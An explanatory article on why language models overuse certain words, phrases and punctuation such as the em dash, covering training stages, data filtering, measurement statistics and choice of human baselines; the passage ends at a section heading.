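# Training data as the source of language models' stylistic tics

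## What a stylistic tic is and where in training it could arise

A stylistic tic in a language model is a word, phrase, punctuation mark or construction that appears clearly more often in the model's output than in comparable human writing. Language models are programs that learn to generate text from a corpus, an enormous collection of mostly human writing that includes web pages, academic papers, encyclopaedia entries and computer code. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, readers have noticed that model-written prose repeats a small set of expressions, and researchers have begun to count them.

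Language models use some words and phrases far more often than people do. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, for 2,000 pieces of creative writing and found the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as in human text. The models they examined used the construction "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as people do. In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) compared articles by nine models with 10,000 human articles on the same topics. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, used "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as the human writers did.

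Each of these figures is the frequency of a pattern in model text divided by its frequency in human text, so 1 means the human rate. The threshold for calling a pattern a tic is a convention. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports on an update to Druck's study that sets the threshold at twice the human rate. By that rule, Claude Opus 5.5 still has 2,548 tics. Ratios in the tens of thousands mostly reflect how rarely people use an expression, such as the name Elara for a character.

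Language models learn from human writing, yet they use some words more often than people do. Juzek and Ward, in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, call this "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation".

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, the entries in a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". The em dash is also a token. Most keyboards have no key for it, so a person usually needs a shortcut or an autocorrect rule to type it, while a model outputs it as readily as a comma (*Em-ergence of the em-dash*, 2026).

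Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats one task trillions of times. The model receives a stretch of real text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. Training thereby lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), a penalty that grows as p, the probability the model gave the actual token xₜ based on the tokens before it, shrinks. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose a dash follows a certain kind of phrase in 3 per cent of cases. A model that predicts 3 per cent has an average penalty of 0.135 on that choice, compared with 0.171 for a model that predicts 10 per cent, so training will push the higher prediction back down.

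The model writes by repeating the same step on its own output. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, then software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A model that had learned the probabilities perfectly, started with no prompt and sampled from them unaltered would use every word and punctuation mark at the same rate as the corpus. Stylistic tics are therefore puzzling, because the pretraining objective penalises overuse.

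Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared the rates of 24 stylistic features in the output of 13 models with their rates in samples of training text. Pythia-410m, a small model that was only pretrained, came fairly close to the corpus, averaging 1.13 times its rate, although 15 of the 24 features were still more than 10% above or below it. The other 12 models averaged 3 to 105 times the corpus rate.

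### The stages of training

The prediction of equal rates can fail at every stage between the raw text and the finished answer. Commercial developers keep most of their methods secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the complete training recipe for a family of open models, including the data, so it can serve as an example of the general pattern.

Training starts with building a corpus. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents, removed spam, non-English pages, repetitive text and duplicates, and kept 9.7 billion. In the final mix, 76.1 per cent of the tokens come from ordinary web pages and 13.6 per cent from academic PDFs, most of which the team converted with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns the image of a printed page into text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 per cent, and books are not listed as a separate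 source.

These shares are sampling weights, the portions of training that each source receives, and they can differ considerably from the portions of raw text. The Olmo team scored web pages with an automatic quality classifier, discarded the lowest scorers and repeated the highest up to seven times. They took the classifier's examples of good text from four collections, three of which (OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat) consist largely of text that chatbots wrote. Pages that resemble a chatbot's answers were presumably more likely to be included in the corpus, and to be repeated. The corpus therefore already differs from human writing in general before training starts.

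Pretraining uses this mix, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of it for Olmo 3. The resulting model has learned many registers, or styles particular to kinds of text, and the preceding words determine which one it uses. After "Dear Sir" it produces a letter, and after a line of code it produces more code. Two shorter rounds follow. One of them, midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens, about 58 per cent of them from sources that the Olmo 3 team labels synthetic, meaning that language models wrote or rewrote most of the text, including maths problems, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning. Researchers call the model at this point a base model. Recent base models are only roughly a record of how people write, though researchers often treat them as one.

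Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it turns a program that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts and answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it now learns to match whoever wrote the answers rather than the whole corpus. For Olmo 3, the writer was often another language model. If the examples overuse a phrase, a model that learns them faithfully will overuse it too.

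Preference training uses answers to the same prompt that people or models have ranked, and makes the favoured kind more probable. Developers do this by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict the ratings and supplies a reward, or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Neither method sets a target for how often a word should appear, like the 3 per cent in the earlier example. If the favoured answers contain "crucial" slightly more often than the rejected ones, training raises the probability of "crucial", and the main limit on the rise is a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Olmo 3 adds a last round of reinforcement learning that rewards, among other things, correct solutions to maths and coding problems. A reward for correctness leaves the wording around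 the solution largely free to drift.

Two studies have followed OLMo-2, the previous generation of the family, through these stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had each version write short stories and found that, for all ten prompts, the stories became more predictable after SFT and more predictable still after DPO. The later stories were 7.0 to 9.2 per cent less surprising per token than the base model's, as measured by an outside model. In a second family, Zephyr, the drop was 24 to 25 per cent. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests a related skill, producing answers at specified frequencies. The gap between requested and actual frequencies widened at every post-training stage of OLMo-2. In another family, Qwen2.5, more training alone did not noticeably widen the gap. On a scale from 0 (a perfect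 match) to 1 (no overlap), the base model and a version trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text both scored roughly 0.2, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

Neither study counts tics, so this evidence is circumstantial. Mahapatra does count them, and finds no statistically significant difference between base and tuned models in four pairs. This is weak evidence against an effect of tuning, because average overuse rose in three of the four pairs, in one of them from 8 to 105 times the corpus rate, and a comparison across 24 very uneven features can easily miss a large effect. Mahapatra also shows that base models can depart from corpus rates.

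The last stage is generation, when the finished model answers a prompt. This stage adds no training text, but it can still change how often a tic appears. Software often uses a setting called temperature to sharpen the probabilities before drawing a token, which makes common choices more likely and rare ones less likely. At 0.7, the value Mahapatra used, two options with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent become roughly 96 and 4.

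The model also has to build on its own words. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that a model adds one token to genuine text during training but continues from its own output in use, so errors accumulate. It also cannot go back and delete. A human writer who reaches for "Not X. Y" for the third time on a page can strike it out, and *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) gives this difference as part of the reason the figure survives in model prose. Mahapatra adds that some features perpetuate themselves, since a heading or a numbered item makes another one likely. This is plausible for lists but less clearly explains the repetition of single words, because the accumulated errors in the entropy research make long outputs more random, whereas a tic is a regular pattern.

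Prompts can also raise a phrase's frequency above its rate in the corpus. People mostly ask assistants for explanations, so the model draws on its explanatory register. If a phrase occurs 10 times per thousand words in explanatory essays and once per thousand elsewhere, and essays make up 5 per cent of the corpus, its overall rate is 1.45 per thousand. A model that writes a typical essay will use the phrase 10 times per thousand words, nearly seven times the corpus rate, even though it matches the essays in its training data. Mahapatra calls this context shift and regards it as the main cause of the largest ratios. Context shift inflates any comparison with a whole corpus, but it cannot explain a tic that remains when the model is compared with human writing of the same kind, which is why the definition requires comparable writing.

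### Three claims about provenance

The provenance of a piece of training text is its source, date, genre and route into the corpus. Explanations of tics by provenance tend to merge three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the feature is present in the training data. The second is that the data explain why the model can produce the feature. The third, and strongest, is that the data explain why the model produces it more often than people do.

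The em dash shows how easily an explanation of why models can use a mark is mistaken for an explanation of why they overuse it. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, a podcast episode on the history of the mark, models use it "precisely because humans have deployed it for hundreds of years". This is surely right about capability, since a model that had never seen a dash would have no reason to write one. But long human use doesn't explain the complaints about dashes, because people have used commas for hundreds of years too and readers don't complain about those. Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* argues that if models had simply picked up the human habit, they would use dashes about as often as people do, and no one would have noticed.

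Comparing versions of the same model gives stronger evidence. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted dashes in essays by Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, before and after post-training. The base model used a few and the tuned version used none. Both had been pretrained on the same corpus, which contained dashes, so the corpus alone cannot determine the rate. Results from newer models support this. Druck found that Claude Opus 5 used dashes at close to the human rate and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 88 per cent below it, and it seems unlikely that either company had removed dashes from its corpus.

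Freeburg draws a related distinction between why the dash was "available for selection" when post-training began and why post-training then selected it, and argues that the dash was available because the corpus had given models a latent leaning towards it. But the Llama base model writes only 0.49 dashes per thousand words, well under the average of 3.23 in Freeburg's own sample of human essays. This rate shows that the model could write dashes, but not that it leaned towards overusing them.

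Training data can still be responsible for overuse, but the feature's presence in the data is not enough to establish this. The corpus, or the part of it that a model draws on when it answers, would have to contain the feature at a higher rate than the present-day writing with which readers compare the answers, and by enough to account for the excess. Otherwise, some later step must have raised an ordinary rate. For instance, *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the overuse of the word "goblin" by OpenAI's models to a reward in post-training, and the word's frequency in books and on the web played little part.

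### The candidate sources

Goedecke guesses that models picked up the dash from old books, because AI companies scanned print books in bulk to get better training text and many dated from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when authors used more dashes than they do now. Others suspect web text, either the conventions of Wikipedia or, in Freeburg's account, pages in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type that is common on technical sites. Post-training is another possible source, because raters may reward a style of writing as well as its substance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his team added em dashes because users liked them. The last possible source is the output of other models, which reaches new ones through synthetic data and the web. Pew Research Center found that a set of words typical of AI writing rose on the web from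 about 12 to 26 uses per 10,000 words between January 2023 and January 2026.

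## Measuring whether a model overuses a feature

Looking for the source of a tic makes sense only after a measurement shows that the model overuses the feature. The arithmetic is simple, and the result depends mostly on which human text researchers compare with the model's output.

### Rates, ratios and rare features

The rate of a feature is its count divided by the number of words, usually expressed per 1,000 words. The overuse ratio is the model's rate divided by the human rate. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared 8 million tokens of text from various models with 8 million tokens of human text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text, or 0.35 and 0.11 times per 1,000 tokens, so the overuse ratio is 3.2.

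A ratio doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Two uses against one give the same ratio as 2,000 against 1,000, and a phrase that never occurs in the human text has no finite ratio at all. Smoothed log-odds deal with both problems. The odds of a feature are its count divided by the count of all other words, and smoothing adds a small number a, often 0.5, to each count so that none is zero. If a feature occurs yₘ times in nₘ words of model text and yₕ times in nₕ words of human text, the score is

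δ = log[(yₘ + a) / (nₘ − yₘ + a)] − log[(yₕ + a) / (nₕ − yₕ + a)]

A score of 0 means equal use, and a positive score means the model uses the feature more. The standard error, which is how far chance alone would typically move the score, is roughly √(1/(yₘ + a) + 1/(yₕ + a)). The smaller count contributes most of this sum, so generating more model text reduces the error only slightly when the feature is rare in the human sample.

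For "one of the most", δ is 1.16 (in natural logarithms), with a standard error of 0.04. This corresponds to a ratio of 3.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.0 to 3.5.

Overuse of rare features is much harder to measure. When Freeburg compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, the base model wrote 4 em dashes in 8,186 words and the tuned model wrote none in 9,241. The smoothed ratio of the base model's rate to the tuned model's is about 10, but its interval runs from about 0.5 to 190, which includes 1, or no difference. An exact calculation gives slightly stronger evidence of a drop. If both versions used dashes equally often, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5 per cent of the time. The tuned model also wrote no dashes in a separate set of roughly 10,000 words, which lowers that chance to just under 1 per cent. The drop is probably real, but its size is very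 uncertain.

Even these figures understate the uncertainty, because they treat every word as an independent draw. Dashes cluster, and a single essay could have contained all four. Resampling whole essays instead of single words accounts for this and usually gives a wider interval.

The choice of measure matters more when a study ranks a whole vocabulary. Raw ratios push very rare words such as "Elara" to the top, while raw differences in rate favour very common words such as "the". Dividing δ by its standard error reduces both biases. Setting *a* for each word in proportion to the word's frequency in a large background corpus also pulls the scores of rare words towards 0 unless there is strong evidence for a difference.

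In very large samples, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared more than 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. They gave each word a log-likelihood score, which measures how far its counts differ from those expected if its rate had stayed the same, and found significant changes in 13 per cent of the shared vocabulary. Some of these changes occurred because the field's topics had changed, with "embedding" becoming less common and "prompt" more common. To separate changes in style from changes in topic, Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from older papers, so that they could compare versions of the same text.

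### What the search actually counts

Software can count a single word almost perfectly, but a construction such as "not X, but Y" needs a search pattern, which also matches ordinary sentences. *Artificial Epanorthosis* reports that 82 per cent of its detector's matches in model text were genuine, compared with 17 per cent in human text. If the detector found 100 matches in each of two equally long samples, about 82 would be genuine in the model's text and 17 in the human text. The model would then be using the construction nearly five times as often, even though the raw counts were equal, assuming that the detector misses the same share of genuine cases in both.

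Scanning errors can distort a baseline for punctuation. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. They found no em dashes in the volumes from 1982 to 1990, because the count depended on how each volume had been scanned. When they counted em dashes, en dashes, double hyphens and spaced hyphens between words together, the rate stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 tokens until 2025. Anyone who searched the early volumes for only the em dash character would get a baseline rate of zero, and any model that used even one em dash would then have an infinite overuse ratio.

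### Em dashes in twelve models

Freeburg, who argues that the dash is a remnant of Markdown, made one of the few comparisons of dash rates across many models. In February and March 2026, Freeburg had twelve models from five companies write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, using each company's default settings. This produced about 10,000 words per model and condition, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote on only three topics. The rates below come from the condition without formatting instructions. The human figure comes from eight published essays of literary criticism, journalism and technical writing, totaling 57,232 words.

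| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Ratio to human mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 2.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
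| Human mean (eight essays) | 3.23 | 1 |

The large differences between models are reliable and don't depend on the human sample, but the small ones are less reliable. When Freeburg reran four of the models without formatting instructions, DeepSeek V3 rose to 8.66 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 8.46, which reversed their order, while GPT-5.4 dropped by about half to 0.75. Length also affects the results. In 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 reached 14.03 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12.91.

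The human mean is much less reliable because the eight essays vary so widely, from 0.33 to 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1's rate is 32 times the lowest of these and 0.6 times the highest. Even if the essays were a random sample, the next one would have a one-in-nine chance of having a higher rate than all eight. The result also depends on which average is used. Five models use dashes at more than twice the human mean, but only three at more than twice the human median of 3.83.

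The sample can support the claims that human writers differ by a factor of about 50 and that even GPT-4.1's rate lies within the range of published prose. It cannot support a precise figure for how much more often GPT-4.1 uses the feature than people in general do. Freeburg acknowledges this and says that claims of overuse need to be qualified by genre and author. Retellings tend to omit this caution. For example, an article from McGill University states that GPT-4.1 has a "3.28x higher frequency" without mentioning that the number is based on eight essays.

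A model can use a feature at a rate within the human range and still have what readers would consider a tic. A few essayists use dashes heavily, but a reader comes across each of them only occasionally. If a popular model uses dashes as often as the essayist who uses them most, the same reader sees the habit every day.

### Words and phrases that most models overuse

Paech and colleagues calculated overuse ratios for words and phrases in fiction that models wrote in response to creative-writing prompts. They took the human frequencies for single words from wordfreq, a general word-frequency library, and those for phrases from a mix of creative writing on Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg. They removed very common words before counting phrases, so "voice barely above a whisper" appears as "voice barely whisper". They kept only patterns that appeared in responses to at least three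 prompts, so that a character's name repeated throughout one story would not dominate the list.

Paech and colleagues then compared the lists for 67 models. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overrepresented words for 66 of the models. "Leaned" and "muttered" each made the list for 82 per cent of models, and "gaze" for 81 per cent. Among three-word phrases, "voice barely whisper" was in the top 40 for 69 per cent of models, "said voice low" for 61 per cent and "air thick scent" for 49 per cent. Models from different companies evidently share many habits, although lists from the same family are the most similar.

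These percentages show how many models share a habit but don't measure how strong it is. Some of the single-word results are also exaggerated because the baseline is English in general, and human fiction too uses verbs like "mutter", "grin" and "nod" more often than that. "Containment" and "addendum", which appear on about three quarters of the lists, probably come from the prompts, because the SCP Foundation, a popular collaborative horror project, presents its stories as containment files with addenda. The phrase lists are more convincing because their baseline contains fiction, although the old books in it may make some modern stock phrases look rarer in human writing than they are now.

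Some repetition is obvious without any baseline. One Mistral model produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts. But a phrase can also score highly because it is a convention of the genre. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the 80 sentence openers they checked that software had flagged as overused. The rest were conventions such as "once upon a time".

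### How the baseline changes the verdict

Published measurements of human dash rates differ by nearly a factor of ten. Pew Research Center found 0.579 em dashes per 1,000 words on English web pages in early 2023. Brewster (2026) analysed 1,276 essays from popular Substack newsletters and found about 1 per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and nearly 5 in 2026. Goedecke cites an estimate of 2.5 to 2.75 per 1,000 words for English in general. The table applies these baselines to two of Freeburg's models.

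| Human baseline | Dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4o's ratio | GPT-5.4's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, early 2023 (Pew Research Center) | 0.58 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Substack before ChatGPT (Brewster) | about 1 | about 4 | about 1.4 |
| General English (Goedecke) | 2.5–2.75 | 1.5–1.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Eight published essays (Freeburg) | 3.23 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Substack in 2026 (Brewster) | nearly 5 | about 0.8 | about 0.3 |

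If a tic means using a feature at least twice as often as humans do, GPT-4o has a dash tic compared with web pages or older newsletters, but not compared with published essays. Even GPT-5.4 overuses dashes compared with the web. The studies don't count dashes in exactly the same way, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

Part of the spread comes from editing. Professional authors and copy editors routinely insert em dashes and casual writers seldom do, so edited prose gives a higher baseline than casual prose. Dialect can matter as much. Goedecke's sample of Nigerian English has 0.22 dashes per 1,000 words, less than a tenth of the general estimate.

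Whether a model overuses a feature can depend on the genre. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports early evidence from the preprint *Artificial Epanorthosis* that models overuse the self-correcting "not X, but Y" figure in some genres and underuse it in others. *Artificial Epanorthosis* therefore recommends separate human baselines for speech, academic prose, older fiction, journalism and social media. A simpler approach is to have the models write on the same subjects as the human writers, as Druck did with web articles.

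Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, applied the same idea to research papers and showed how much the year of the human baseline matters. Papers on language technology used "rather than" 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.993 times in 2026. GPT models that wrote papers from the same titles and abstracts used it more often than either, so they overuse it by both baselines. A model that used it 0.5 times per 1,000 words would overuse it only by the 2019 baseline, since its rate would be nearly four times the 2019 rate but about half the 2026 rate.

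Models have probably influenced much of the human writing published since 2022, because people write with them or pick up their habits. Using this writing as the baseline makes a model's overuse look smaller. Suppose a model uses a phrase ten times as often as people do and wrote a fifth of the supposedly human baseline. The baseline rate is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times the true human rate, and the measured ratio drops from 10 to about 3.6.

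No single correction can undo this, because the frequency of each feature has changed differently. In the CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 tokens in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 between 2022 and 2024, and reached 1.23 in 2026. A 2024 baseline would therefore hide much of a model's overuse of "delve", but a 2026 baseline would not. Dashes have also become more common in other kinds of writing, including medical preprints and, according to *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), US politicians' press releases.

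Most careful studies therefore use human text from before ChatGPT. This avoids contamination, but the baseline becomes more outdated each year because human style changes on its own, and researchers can mistake that change for a model's tic. For example, Kosch and colleagues found that words in CHI papers began to get longer around 2021 or 2022, before their authors could have used ChatGPT.

The right baseline also depends on the question. To decide whether readers would notice a feature, researchers should compare the model's output with current human writing of the same kind. To test whether the model's habit came from old books or web pages, they also need the feature's rate in those sources.

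### Models from the second half of 2026

The em dash, the best-known tic, has largely disappeared from the newest models. Druck found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, uses em dashes 99 per cent less often than Opus 5. Opus 5 was close to the human rate, while Opus 5.5 clearly underuses them compared with human articles from before ChatGPT. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found a similar change in Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. According to 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), a Chinese report on the tests, the model's predecessor averaged 6.4 em dashes per reply to 900 English questions, while Fable 5.2 uses one in about every 20 replies. The new replies are also 43 per cent shorter, but the drop per word is still almost 99 per cent.

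Other features still appear far more often in model output than in human writing. Opus 5.5 uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers in Druck's sample. GPT-6 Astra uses corrective phrasing such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as they do, but uses a set of well-known AI words and phrases 29 per cent less often.

Whether a model's writing is becoming more human overall depends on the measure. Franzen reports that the divergence between the model's word frequencies and those of human text fell by 19 per cent, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, but the number of tics fell by only 4 per cent. The results differ because common words have the most influence on the divergence score, while a count of tics gives rare and common phrases equal weight. Neither measures how natural the prose seems to a reader. In Artificial Analysis's comparison of the two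 Fable models, the version with almost no dashes had an estimated 25 per cent chance of being the more natural one.

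## How the make-up of a corpus becomes a rate in the output

If a tic comes from the corpus, its rate should follow, at least roughly, from what the corpus contains. The simplest prediction is a weighted average.

### A weighted average of the sources

Let wᵢ be the sampling weight of source i and rᵢ the rate of a feature in that source. A model that reproduced its corpus perfectly would use the feature at the rate

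r = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

A hypothetical corpus has three sources, which use the invented phrase "a lantern for the reader" at different rates. Forum posts make up 70 per cent of the text and contain the phrase once per 100,000 words. Reference pages make up 25 per cent and contain it 4 times per 100,000 words. Essays make up 5 per cent but contain it 40 times per 100,000 words. The whole corpus averages 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.7 uses per 100,000 words, and more than half of those uses come from the essays.

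If developers train the model on the essays four times and on everything else once, every 100 words of original text become 115 words of training text, 20 of them from essays. The essays' weight rises to 17 per cent, and the phrase's rate more than doubles. A quality filter can raise the rate as much without repeating any text. The filter assumed in the table keeps 10 per cent of the forum posts, 60 per cent of the reference pages and 80 per cent of the essays.

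| Training mix | Forum posts | Reference pages | Essays | Uses per 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 70% | 25% | 5% | 3.7 |
| Essays shown four times | 61% | 22% | 17% | 8.4 |
| Quality filter | 27% | 58% | 15% | 8.7 |
| Filter, then essays shown four times | 18% | 39% | 42% | 18.6 |

No choice of weights can push the average above 40, the rate in the essays. If the mix of sources explains how often a model uses a feature, at least one source must therefore contain the feature at least that often. An article from McGill University gives a rate of about 1.62 em dashes per 1,000 words for OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that resembles models' training data. In Freeburg's essay test, GPT-4.1 wrote 10.62 per 1,000 words, and the most dash-heavy human essay had 17.12. A mixture of OpenWebText and prose like that essay would reach GPT-4.1's rate only if the essay-like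 prose had a weight of 58 per cent. Ordinary web text therefore can't explain the rate without either a source that has many more em dashes, such as the old books Goedecke proposes, or a later step in training.

The formula also gives four copies of a text exactly four times the weight of one, which research on memorisation suggests is wrong for rare text. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the number of times models reproduced a training sequence word for word rose faster than in proportion to its number of copies, and that models almost never reproduced sequences with a single copy. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern for email addresses in the archive of the energy company Enron. The researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in a model's training data (about 1 in 600) and 1,191 of the 4,422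 that appeared at least 50 times (about 1 in 4). The rate hardly changed until an address had appeared more than 13 times.

These curves don't apply directly to style, because an address is one exact string, while a phrase turns up in thousands of different sentences. They do suggest that the average overstates the effect of a phrase found in only a handful of documents. But heavy repetition may give a small source more influence than the formula predicts.

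### Quality filters also select for style

The filter in the example above changed only the balance between sources. A real filter can also favour pages in a particular style within each source, which changes the rates rᵢ as well as the weights.

Early filters favoured certain wording almost by design. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from its published description. The filter used short word sequences to distinguish books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText from random web pages, and the rebuilt version was right 91.7 per cent of the time. A phrase more common in books than on the web would therefore tend to raise a page's score. The preferred text also has more dashes. OpenWebText's rate is nearly three times the 0.58 per 1,000 words that Pew counted on English web pages in early 2023, although the two counts may not have used the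 same method.

Newer filters use a small language model to score pages for educational value, typically from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style affects the score. They had the open model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, and ran both versions through three public filters. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with one filter, FineWeb-Edu, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with the other two. The FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas they checked. With a cut-off of 3, the filters accepted between 5 and just over 7 per cent of the pages that had scored 2 or lower before the rewrite.

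A chatbot wrote all the higher-scoring versions, so the filters may have been responding to chatbot prose in general rather than Wikipedia's style in particular. This would not be surprising, since such filters are trained on scores that other chatbots assign. On 100 pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower than a chatbot did. Having the same model rewrite the pages in some other style would have helped separate the two explanations.

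*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filtering works by throwing out bad pages, and that the surviving pages need not resemble the examples of good text used to train the filter. A filter may therefore not pull the whole corpus towards the text it scores highly. One filter, trained on a set of chatbot answers called OpenOrca, had partly learned to favour short texts. Filters clearly select for features of style, but it's hard to predict which ones from their training examples. These studies measured filters, selected text and benchmark scores, which don't show how much a filter changes the style of a model's output.

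### What the prompt does to the weights

Even a perfect average applies only to text that a model generates from nothing. Once there is a prompt, the model favours the register that fits it, so the fixed weights become the probability of each source given the context:

r(c) = Σᵢ P(i | c) rᵢ, where P(i | c) = wᵢ P(c | i) / Σⱼ wⱼ P(c | j)

Here c is the context, meaning the prompt and whatever the model has already written, and P(c | i) is the probability that text from source i would begin that way. The formula describes how the model's predictions should behave if it has learned which kinds of wording go together, even though it has no list of sources. For simplicity, the formula also assumes that the phrase is spread evenly within each source.

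Suppose a base model trained on the raw mix receives the title and opening sentence of an essay, which make the text 80 per cent likely to come from the essay source. The model will then use "a lantern for the reader" about 33 times per 100,000 words. If it receives a casual, forum-style question instead, that likelihood might be only 2 per cent, and the rate falls to 2 per 100,000. The model and the corpus are the same, but the rates differ by a factor of 16, and neither rate is close to the average of 3.7.

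| Prompt | Forum posts | Reference pages | Essays | Uses per 100,000 words | With essays shown four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of an essay | 2% | 18% | 80% | 32.7 | 37.9 |
| Casual question | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2.0 | 4.2 |

Human essayists in this example use the phrase 40 times per 100,000 words, so the model slightly underuses it in essays. People on forums use it once per 100,000 words, so the model uses it twice as often as they do in chat, even though it gives the essay source a very low probability there. Showing the model the essays four times raises the rate in essays by 16 per cent but more than doubles the rate in chat, to over four times the human rate. A source full of some feature therefore does the most to create a tic in registers where people rarely use that feature, because even a small probability of the wrong register adds a lot to a low human rate. In a finished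 assistant, the example answers from post-training act as one more source, and a chat prompt makes that source far more probable than any forum.

In Mahapatra's counts across 13 models, em dashes appeared on average at 18 per cent of their rate in the corpus samples, and semicolons at 3 per cent. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of em dashes, at 1.3 times the corpus rate. Headings averaged 169 times the corpus rate, but only about 8 times when one model that inserted them in nearly every answer is excluded. Mahapatra attributes these differences to context shift, because expository text has many headings, while semicolons are more common in narrative.

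American and British English offer a better test, because a writer usually has to choose one form or the other. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six public corpora. The American form accounted for 73 to 87 per cent of the matches. A classifier that also considers grammar and word combinations put the American share at 72 to 80 per cent. They then asked ten models to answer questions in "English". The classifier labelled 66 to 79 per cent of the answers American, which is about what the plain average predicts.

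Asking for British English instead lowered GPT-4o's American share from 79 to 45 per cent on encyclopaedic questions and from 77 to 35 per cent on conversational ones. The share for a smaller model, StableLM-2-1.6B, fell only from 74 to 70 per cent on the encyclopaedic questions. Classification errors probably don't explain all the remaining American answers, since the classifier mislabelled only about one in ten British news articles as American.

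The agreement between corpus and output is limited evidence of where the rate comes from. Most of the ten models were trained on corpora that their developers have not published in full. Nayeem and Rafiei also checked 21 public post-training datasets, where 76 per cent of the matching forms were American too. The output would therefore look much the same whichever stage of training had set the rate. A more informative result is that a brief instruction in the prompt roughly halved GPT-4o's rate, with no change to the training data.

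Most models keep some of their own style even when a long prompt should make the kind of source text clear. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of published texts in many genres and compared their continuations with the real ones. The comparison used six scales of style, which the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. Most models wrote in a denser, more informational and less conversational style than the human authors, and referred to people and things more explicitly. Human writers also become more informational as a text goes on, but comparing with the real continuations accounts for that. A few models reproduced the original style very closely, so the shift isn't inevitable. It may occur because the models still give some weight to expository text, or because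 of post-training, which is hard to rule out since most of them were chat models.

### Experiments with mixtures and source labels

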